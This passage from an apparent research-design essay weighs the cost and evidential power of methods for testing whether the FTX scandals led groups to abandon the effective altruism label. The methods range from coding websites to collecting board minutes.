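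### Cost and persuasive power

The more likely a result is under one explanation than under the others, the more it should change a reader's mind. If a finding is twice as likely when the scandals were a major cause as when they weren't, a reader who began at 50% should move to 67%, and if it is five times as likely, to 83%. The last column below applies this to the claim that the scandals were a major cause of the separation. The figures are rough judgements, and an equally clear result in the other direction should lower a reader's confidence by about as much.

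| Design, cheapest first | Likely cost | Where a clear result should move someone who starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with more or less FTX money | A few weeks with public grant lists, once the websites have been coded | 60% |
| Countries | A few more weeks | 55%, though up to 70% for the policy explanation |
| AI safety and EA's other causes | Several months for two coders | 67% |
| Experiments | Tens of thousands of dollars for the public, and much more for officials | 60%, though up to 85% for the claim that FTX still harms the label today |
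| Minutes, emails and interviews | A year or more, and the cooperation of many boards | 83% |

The cost of the experiments is the easiest to estimate. The Manifund page *David Moss* records a withdrawal of $26,760, and the full programme will have cost more because Open Philanthropy also funded it. Officials would be more expensive to recruit than members of the public, and many would refuse.

Records deserve the highest figure because they can show that a group made its decision before a supposed cause existed, which coding the content of websites cannot do. But the minutes of one board explain only that board's decision. To reach 83%, a researcher would need records from perhaps 20 or 30 groups, including some that kept the effective altruism label, and groups with embarrassing motives might refuse to share theirs.

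The comparison between cause areas is therefore the best place to start. Coding the websites would produce a dated list of every group that dropped the label, inside and outside AI safety. The researcher could then ask those groups for their records, beginning with any that changed their websites in the winter of 2022–23.
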